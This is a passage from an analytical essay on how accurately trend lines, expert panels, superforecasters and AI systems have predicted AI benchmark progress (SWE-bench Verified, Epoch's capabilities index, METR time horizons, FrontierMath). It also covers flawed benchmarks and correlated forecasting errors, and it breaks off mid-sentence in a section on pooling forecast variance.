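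The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the growing use of inference compute. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were still too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress on this benchmark. When GPT-5 came out, Aaron Staley, a commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), noted that the best score was about 75% and would have to reach 85% by the end of that month to match the scenario's trend.

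The 54% forecast was for a particular simple harness, so it should not be scored against Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with that harness and 62.2% with the best public one, a difference of about 29 points. The harness could therefore account for the whole 27-point gap between the forecast and Opus 4.5's score. Scoring the forecast properly would require running a leading model from January 2026 with the original harness and its message limit.

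Cybench scores from the simple harness and the best public agents also need to be kept separate. The low and high forecasts are only 11 points apart, which the researchers thought was because few people had yet tried to get the best out of models on the benchmark. A high score in January 2026 could therefore come from better harnesses as well as better models. The forecast date for a 90% score is easier to check, since reaching that score before April 2026 would fall outside the interval. The RE-Bench interval is almost eight years wide, so it would count as correct in nearly any plausible case and would be of little use to a planner.

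### When the benchmark itself is wrong

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that makes the SWE-bench Verified forecast harder to interpret. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, or 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of those 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. In September 2026, Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

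About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so the 87% forecast could not have come true and Claude Opus 4.5 would already have been close to the maximum. In practice, a model can score higher than this, because a faulty test may reject one correct solution and accept another, and a model that has seen the official solution can reproduce what the test requires.

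Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that scores on SWE-bench Verified could reach 100%. Multiplying their forecast by 0.836 gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The result is 73%, about 8 points too low instead of 6 points too high. (Refitting the curve with a lower ceiling would also change its slope, so the real correction would be different.)

The forecast of the published score was about 6 points too high, and the audit doesn't change that. It does make the score harder to interpret as a measure of programming ability, because faulty tests lower scores, problems seen in training raise them, and the audit's figures don't show which effect was larger for Claude Opus 4.5. The 6-point error is therefore not proof that the method predicts coding ability to within 6 points.

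### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One faulty benchmark does less damage when it is part of a large collection. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from 37 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses a formula like this one to give each model $m$ a capability $K_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $d_b$:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} \approx \sigma\big(a_b (K_m - d_b)\big)$$

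The constant $a_b$ sets how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. Because the benchmarks overlap, Epoch AI can compare models that never took the same tests and extend the scale with harder tests as models master the older ones. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Forecasters can convert an index forecast back to a benchmark score, but the same gain on the index can produce very different gains in score. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and $a_b = 0.15$, a model with an index of 150 would score 50%, and one with an index of 164 would score 89%. Another 14 points on the index would raise the score only to 98.5%.

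According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The table below shows a simple backtest using Epoch AI's scores. It fits a straight line to the successive record scores in each of two periods and extends each line to 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a score of 162.5.

| Models used for the fit | Points per year | Forecast for June 2026 | Error |
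|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 2.3 | 133.2 | 29.3 too low |
| o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.0 | 162.1 | 0.4 too low |

The same method gave a very accurate forecast from August 2025 and a useless one from June 2024. A forecaster could not have known from the earlier scores that reasoning models were about to change the trend.

The small error also makes the method look better than it would have at the time. Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in, so a forecaster in August 2025 would have worked from slightly different numbers. The scores are uncertain too. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the recent rate.

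The date of the change also depends on the analysis. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in units of human working time. It gives models a set of mostly software tasks and records how long skilled people take to complete each one. For each model, it then fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success:

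$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t = h$, the model has a 50% chance of success. METR also reports the much shorter task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

tdo's post gives METR's original time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a $\beta$ of about 0.57, so the model would have about a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. GPT-5 would therefore be unreliable on two-hour tasks but would still complete some longer ones.

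One problem with forecasts based on these horizons is that equal proportional increases may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's estimates for leading models rose across nearly all of that 2-to-30-minute range and beyond it, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Part of the apparent speed-up in those years may therefore come from the tasks, though this can't explain the growth beyond 60 minutes.

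The other problem is a shortage of long tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people 8 hours or less, according to a progress report by METR (2026). If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the results give little evidence about the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

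### Which years to fit

Once a forecaster has decided to assume exponential growth, the most important choice is which years to include in the fit. If the horizon doubles every $T$ days, then after $n$ days

$$h = h_0 \times 2^{\,n/T}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. The table shows the horizons forecast for that date using three doubling times. METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

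| Models included in the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast for 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times | 3.2 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 6.2 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 14.8 hours |

The forecast from the longest window is too low by a factor of almost four, and the one from the shortest is about 23% too high. The actual growth between the two models corresponds to a doubling every 97 days.

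METR (2026) published the 89-day figure on 29 January 2026, after fitting it to models from 2024 and 2025. That data includes most of the growth the figure is supposed to predict here, so the figure should not count as a successful forecast made in February 2025. A forecaster at that time had only a handful of models released since the start of 2024, and METR did not publish its first estimate, a doubling about every seven months, until March.

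METR also changed its method when it produced the 89-day figure. It added tasks and moved to new testing software, and its estimate for the same GPT-5 model rose 56%, from 137 to 214 minutes. METR said that the new estimates were generally within its earlier confidence intervals, which shows how wide those intervals were. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered its recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. The gap between the 15-hour forecast and the 12-hour measurement is about the same size, so the comparison is too rough to show that growth was slower than the 89-day trend.

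A fairer test starts from what forecasters knew at the end of January 2026. The leading model in METR's new table was then Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 73 days later. For that date, the 89-day doubling time gives a horizon of 9.4 hours and the 207-day doubling time gives 6.8 hours. Both forecasts are too low, but they are much closer together than those made from February 2025. A forecast a few months ahead depends less on the choice of window and more on the exact score of the starting model.

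Longer forecasts depend mostly on which doubling time is used. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the 207-day doubling time gives about 41 hours a year later, roughly one working week, while the 89-day doubling time gives about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

There are reasonable arguments for each window. A long one averages out lucky models and changes in the benchmark, while a short one adapts faster when developers find a new way to improve models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January update, put the recent growth at about ten times a year, compared with about three times before 2024. It nevertheless predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute and can no longer grow so quickly. A careful forecast would give some probability to each rate instead of adopting the fastest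 one because it fitted last year's models. (Forecasting panels have also tried to predict the time horizon.)

### On trend overall, ahead in hacking

Even a correct forecast of general capability can miss an important skill. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models exceeded that trend too. Someone planning defences a year ahead from the first estimate would have expected models to complete tasks 2.8 times as long, while the revised rate implies 5.9 times as long.

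General capability was close to its trend in April 2026. The best model in Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro, had an index of 161.7, which was 1.5 points above the line fitted to models up to August 2025.

Some people have also described Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026, as on trend overall. This is harder to establish because METR could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, which fits both the 89-day trend and much faster growth. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that capability jumped at Mythos but the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged.

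The two trends can diverge because an index averages over many skills. Suppose cybersecurity results made up a tenth of an index. If they were 10 points above their trend and everything else was on trend, the index would be only 1 point above its own, which is less than the uncertainty in most models' scores. A government worried about cyberattacks therefore needs a separate forecast for cyber tasks, with a wider interval than the one for the index.

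### New evidence from November 2026

METR investigated Anthropic's internal research in the autumn of 2026 and published a report on 5 November, which the Indian Express quotes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR found that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

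At first sight this conflicts with Epoch AI's steady 14 points a year. But one developer can speed up by catching up with the others, without the best score in the field rising any faster. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's models gained 7.0 points in the six months from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and 12.5 points in the six and a half months from there to Claude Fable 5. That is an increase from about 14 points a year to 23. Claude Opus 4.5 was 3 points behind the leading model when it came out, while Claude Fable 5 took the lead. (These rates depend on just three models, whose scores are uncertain by several points.)

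Unreleased models also explain part of the difference. METR's analysis included several that Anthropic had kept for internal use, and thezvi argues that a single jump at Mythos no longer fits the data once they are counted. Outsiders who extrapolate from public results will therefore tend to underestimate what developers already have.

METR also extended its ageing set of tasks. For its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the added tasks include much longer ones and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. For example, when METR asked models to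 design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Developers can most easily use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, which are also the easiest tasks to put in a benchmark. A trend fitted to these tasks may correctly predict the next score on similar ones but overestimate progress on work that is hard to grade.

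In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam makes a broader version of this argument by comparing extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He says that the length of the real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. The OpenAI data cover only four months, and everyday work differs from METR's tasks in many ways. His comparison is a good reason not to treat a forecast of the time horizon as a forecast of how much work AI will do, but it doesn't show that the horizon will grow more slowly on METR's tasks.

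## How well experts and forecasters have predicted benchmark scores

Unlike a fitted trend, forecasters can take into account news that has not yet affected any published score, such as a new training method. Since 2021, several organisations have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters to predict benchmark scores, often a year or more ahead. Most of these forecasts were too low, a few by a very wide margin, but one group of 421 people got several of the 2025 scores nearly right.

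### How organisers collect and score judgement

The simplest method is a survey, in which each person answers alone and usually only once. A tournament adds prizes for accuracy, and in some tournaments the participants also argue with each other and revise their answers. A panel is a survey of the same people over months or years, so the organisers can see who changes their mind and who turns out to be right. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. The forecasting website Metaculus combines its users' predictions into one crowd forecast without trading. Organisers often recruit superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

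The usual measure of accuracy for a yes/no question is the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (The version described earlier for multiple-choice tests adds up the same squares over all the options.)

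In 2022, for example, a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025. A group of experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, so the superforecasters' score is $(0.023 - 1)^2 = 0.955$ and the experts' is $(0.086 - 1)^2 = 0.835$. Both are close to 1, the worst possible score. If no system had reached that level, the superforecasters would have scored better than the experts, but by less than 0.01.

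The Brier score gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$ can expect a score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$.

For a numerical question, such as next year's best score on a benchmark, each forecaster gives a probability distribution and the organisers check where the result falls in it. About one result in twenty should fall above a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile.

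### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

The MMLU forecasts that Chinchilla beat came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up in August 2021. The group recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each question (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). The forecasters predicted the best score that would be reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

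The biggest surprise was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. They also underestimated the MMLU score by about ten points, and both results were far out in the tails of their forecast distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a test of recognising actions in videos, and somewhat slower on a test of recognising images altered to fool the model.

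Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. According to Steinhardt's follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the previous record was about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the same forecast would have been almost 6 points too high. The size of the miss therefore depended heavily on luck, but a good forecast would have given a sudden jump more probability. A commenter on Steinhardt's first post pointed out that few people had yet tried to do well on MATH, and that the best score on an older benchmark, Lambada, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

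Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution the forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit had kept the MMLU result outside his 90% interval. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast with no such limit. The score reached in June 2022 was at roughly the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

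Some forecasters did better in the second year. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, but they could have avoided part of the error. Their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74.2%.

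Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. For MATH, he had listed several possible improvements and assumed that only some would happen, but most did. He had also forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. These errors would have made his forecast too low, but he made another in the opposite direction by overlooking that the next record-holder might have less specialised mathematical training than Minerva, as it did. Two results are too few to show that he or Metaculus can forecast benchmark scores reliably.

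### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The institute rewarded the 169 participants for both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Some participants were superforecasters and the others were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biological risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an outcome. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

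| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they may have been more optimistic about technology in general rather than more knowledgeable about AI. On the tournament's climate technology questions, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts overestimated it more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' forecast was 60 times the actual amount and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Across all 38 questions, the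 two groups were about equally accurate.

Neither group's members beat either of two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the recent trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions favoured simple rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the sudden rise on MATH.

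Steinhardt reports that in the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%, because they hadn't taken Minerva into account. They later raised it, and at least one participant cited the 2021 contest as a reason not to underestimate progress again, but the final forecasts were still too low. Cash prizes don't seem to have solved the problem elsewhere either. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that a set of forecasts commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

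### The expert panel since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute began the three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel includes more than 300 experts, among them computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panelists answer new questions every month and explain their reasoning. Three of their benchmark forecasts can already be usefully compared with actual results, although none of the forecast dates has arrived.

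| Benchmark | Experts' forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Median of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| FrontierMath | 23% of experts expected AI to master it by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Median of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on problems from programming competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the panel answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025. GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problem set for the third quarter of 2025. The institute treats this score as a minimum for the final result, so the experts' forecast for 2026 was already too low around the start of that year.

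Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a higher figure than 33% for the best score by the end of 2025: 53%. The hard set had only 15 problems, according to a comment at the end of the institute's article, so 33% corresponds to five solved problems and 53% to eight. The difference could come from a different model, a different quarter's problem set or more attempts at each problem. A cautious estimate is "at least 33%", and the forecast was too low on either figure.

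Even so, a test with 15 problems is a poor way to measure the speed of progress. A model with a true success rate of 20% would have a 16% chance of solving at least five. According to the same comment, the leading models had each solved one problem when the panel received the question, but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2's five therefore included only two problems that no model had solved before.

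FrontierMath consists of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In December 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 for science and math* reported a score of 40.3% on the three easier tiers. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, discloses that OpenAI funded its development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Todd's figure of 94% comes from September 2026.

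The two scores are therefore hard to compare. If every one of those errors had made the official answer wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 58% on the original version. GPT-5.2's 40.3% would then have been about 69% of the possible maximum, and the later rise would look much smaller. The true effect must be smaller than this, because not every error changes the answer. Even with the correction, the panel's forecast was too cautious, since fewer than a quarter of the experts expected AI to master the benchmark by 2030, and a model came close in 2026.

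*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. It rose to 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results.

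The panel's medians are close to what the slowest of the trends described earlier would give. If the starting point is 1.5 hours on 20 April, a doubling time of 207 days gives about 3.5 hours at the end of the year, compared with 5.8 hours for a doubling time of 131 days and 10.9 hours for 89 days. The panel's forecast therefore implies that the faster growth since 2023 would stop.

The experts' longer forecast is odder, with a median date of 2030 for a horizon of 8 hours. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about 1.2 doublings, so their two answers imply that the horizon would take more than two years to double from 2027 on. A group's median answers need not be consistent with each other, but a panellist who had compared the two might have changed one. The superforecasters said 2028, which is easier to reconcile with their forecast for 2026.

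Specialists made the same sort of mistake about METR's other measure, the 50% time horizon. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its writer's mid-January forecast for 2026 looked clearly too conservative by early March.

### Forecasts that were accurate or too high

The best evidence that people don't always underestimate AI, as they did in these cases, is a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). They forecast the best scores at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the actual scores.

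| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because some respondents answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. The RE-Bench result comes from five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and stronger, untested models might have scored higher.

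The respondents were also unusual. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the others, so optimism does not seem to explain the group's accuracy.

Their worst miss was on Cybench, a hacking test. Many respondents forecast low scores because they thought developers would avoid reporting high ones, which would bring them more scrutiny. Others judged the test to be hard and didn't extrapolate its earlier scores. Following the trend more carefully might not have helped much, since Pimpale and colleagues did extrapolate, and their forecast of 66% for the best score in January 2026 was also far too low.

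*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised this estimate to about 75%. A development that the scenario placed a year after publication would take about 18 months to arrive at 65% of the pace, and 16 months at 75%.

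The scenario's clearest benchmark error was predicting a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Its time horizon forecast is harder to grade because the original graph contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace predicted by the model the graph was supposed to plot.

The overall grade also depends on how the graders combine their results. Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. The graders explain why they prefer the lower figures, and to their credit, that choice makes their scenario look worse. Still, "65%" is best treated as a rough summary rather than a measurement. *AI 2027* also described the course of events its writers thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecasts, so it isn't surprising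 that actual events have been slower.

Individuals have made much larger errors in the same direction. *2025 in AI predictions* records one person's forecast that a model would score 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and gives 37.2% as the best score achieved.

Company leaders have made even bolder predictions, though these are harder to score. In December 2024, Elon Musk of xAI said it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence during the US presidential term that ends in January 2029. None of them named a test for checking his prediction. Musk's deadline has passed without any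 AI that clearly fits his description, and the other two deadlines have not yet passed.

### Benjamin Todd's comparison

Todd, who writes about AI and is on the LEAP panel, compared many of these forecasts in October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. He thought the overoptimistic forecasts came mostly from company leaders and were only slightly off. He suggests that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

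This is generous to the company leaders. A range of six to 18 months counts them as right even when something takes three times as long as they said, and their most ambitious claims have no agreed test. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare after many of the results were known. A list that started with SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam would have left a different impression. His comparison is good evidence that several prominent groups predicted progress that was too slow on several important measures, but it doesn't show how often forecasters in general predict too low.

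His account of his own errors is more useful because he gives the numbers and his reasoning. In August 2025, he forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they passed that before the end of 2025. His 2026 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, 23%, was also too low, though it was higher than the average for every group on the panel. He did better on the 80% time horizon, forecasting 6 hours by the end of 2026, about twice the panel's medians. He thinks he may have been too optimistic about AI companies' revenue. By his count, three of his forecasts were within his intervals and two were much too slow.

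He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often put his forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable given the uncertainty, and his forecasts would have been more accurate if progress had slowed.

The other reason was that he hadn't fully allowed for the S-shape of benchmark curves, on which a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. FrontierMath shows how much this matters. The best score went from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025. A straight line through those two points gives 78% a year later. On the S-shaped curve, the natural measure is the logarithm of the odds:

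$$\log\frac{0.02}{0.98} = -3.89, \qquad \log\frac{0.40}{0.60} = -0.41$$

This is a rise of 3.49. Another equal rise gives 3.08, which converts back to a score of 96%. The actual score was 94% by September 2026. The close match is partly luck, because two data points are a weak basis for a forecast and the correction of the benchmark accounts for some of the rise. A forecaster who drew the straight line, or expected smaller gains after such a big year, would have predicted a score that was much too low.

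Todd's last example, mathematics research, was an even greater surprise. He cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd himself had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7%. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the solution, and Todd says confirmation could take several years.

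### One error counted many times

The forecasts that were too low were not independent errors. The same improvement in reasoning can raise scores on mathematics, programming and long tasks together, so a forecaster who fails to foresee it will be wrong about all of them. Counting each low forecast separately can therefore make forecasters look worse than they are.

The four AI results from the 2022 tournament show how much this matters. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would make all four occurring together a one-in-32,000 event:

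$$0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023 \approx 0.00003$$

Anyone who saw that happen would have to conclude that the forecasters' whole approach was wrong. But suppose AI does well on the other three tests in any world where it wins Olympiad gold by 2025. The probability of all four is then the probability of the gold medal, 2.3%, or about one in 43, so the result would still be embarrassing for the forecasters, but much less so.

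The arrival of reasoning models is the obvious candidate for a common cause of the later misses. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year, less than half the pace of the best reasoning models. A forecaster who underestimated how much reasoning models would improve would have been too low on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon, so these three misses should count as closer to one miss than to three independent ones.

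The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting experts see the whole period from 2022 to 2026 as one big correlated failure and expect forecasts to be less biased in future. Others suspect that AI is unusual, and that the normal method of starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly works worse for it than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws.

The timing of the misses makes the first explanation less convincing. Forecasters were too low in 2021 and 2022, before reasoning models existed. They were too low again in LEAP, which began nine months after the first of those models appeared, when forecasters already had data on the faster trend. Misses in separate years, with time to learn in between, are stronger evidence of a habit of forecasting too low than misses on several benchmarks in one year. But the Metaculus crowd did well in 2023 and the AI Digest's respondents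 did fairly well in 2025, so not all forecasters share the habit, and it can be corrected.

If past forecasts were too low because people keep expecting a return to slower growth, it makes sense to raise new ones. If they were too low only because people didn't foresee reasoning models, the current trend already includes the gains from those models, and adding the average past miss to a forecast based on that trend would count those gains twice.

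### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have recently become very good at general forecasting. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the leading models were still worse than the best human forecasters. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters.

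ForecastBench, the institute's test, takes some questions from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The comparison between superforecasters and AI systems is indirect, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and the AI systems now answer different questions. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to account for the difference. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of the questions depend more on access to data than on judgement. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

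Neither kind of question isolates AI capabilities, and the institute's results include no separate score for AI capabilities. Success on ForecastBench is therefore little evidence that a system can predict next year's best benchmark score. The superforecasters also did well on general questions but still underestimated AI.

There is little direct evidence, and it is discouraging. Astral Codex Ten says the best AI forecasters, like the best human forecasters, have underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Asking a system to assume that progress will be fast doesn't seem to help. According to the experts the blog consulted, the system just raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out the consequences.

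Combining more AI forecasts may not help much either. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, reports that 86% of the winners of a recent competition for AI forecasters combined several forecasts. Averaging removes errors that differ between forecasts, but if every system relies on the same historical rates, the average will also be too low. A proper test would record forecasts from many AI systems for a fixed list of benchmarks before the results exist, then score them against human forecasters and a simple trend line.

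## What disagreement among forecasters shows

Disagreement among forecasters, meaning the spread between their central estimates, is only part of the uncertainty about the future, though people often treat it as a measure of the whole. Each forecaster also has a stated uncertainty, which is the width of their own probability distribution. The forecasters may also all make the same error, for example because they all trust a benchmark with a faulty answer key. This shared error doesn't appear in anyone's forecast, so the organiser of a survey can't calculate it from the answers.

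### Adding up the variance

Suppose $n$ forecasters each give a probability distribution for next year's best score on a benchmark, and forecaster $i$'s distribution has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. To pool them, the organiser imagines picking one forecaster at random and then drawing a score from that person's distribution. The variance of the result is

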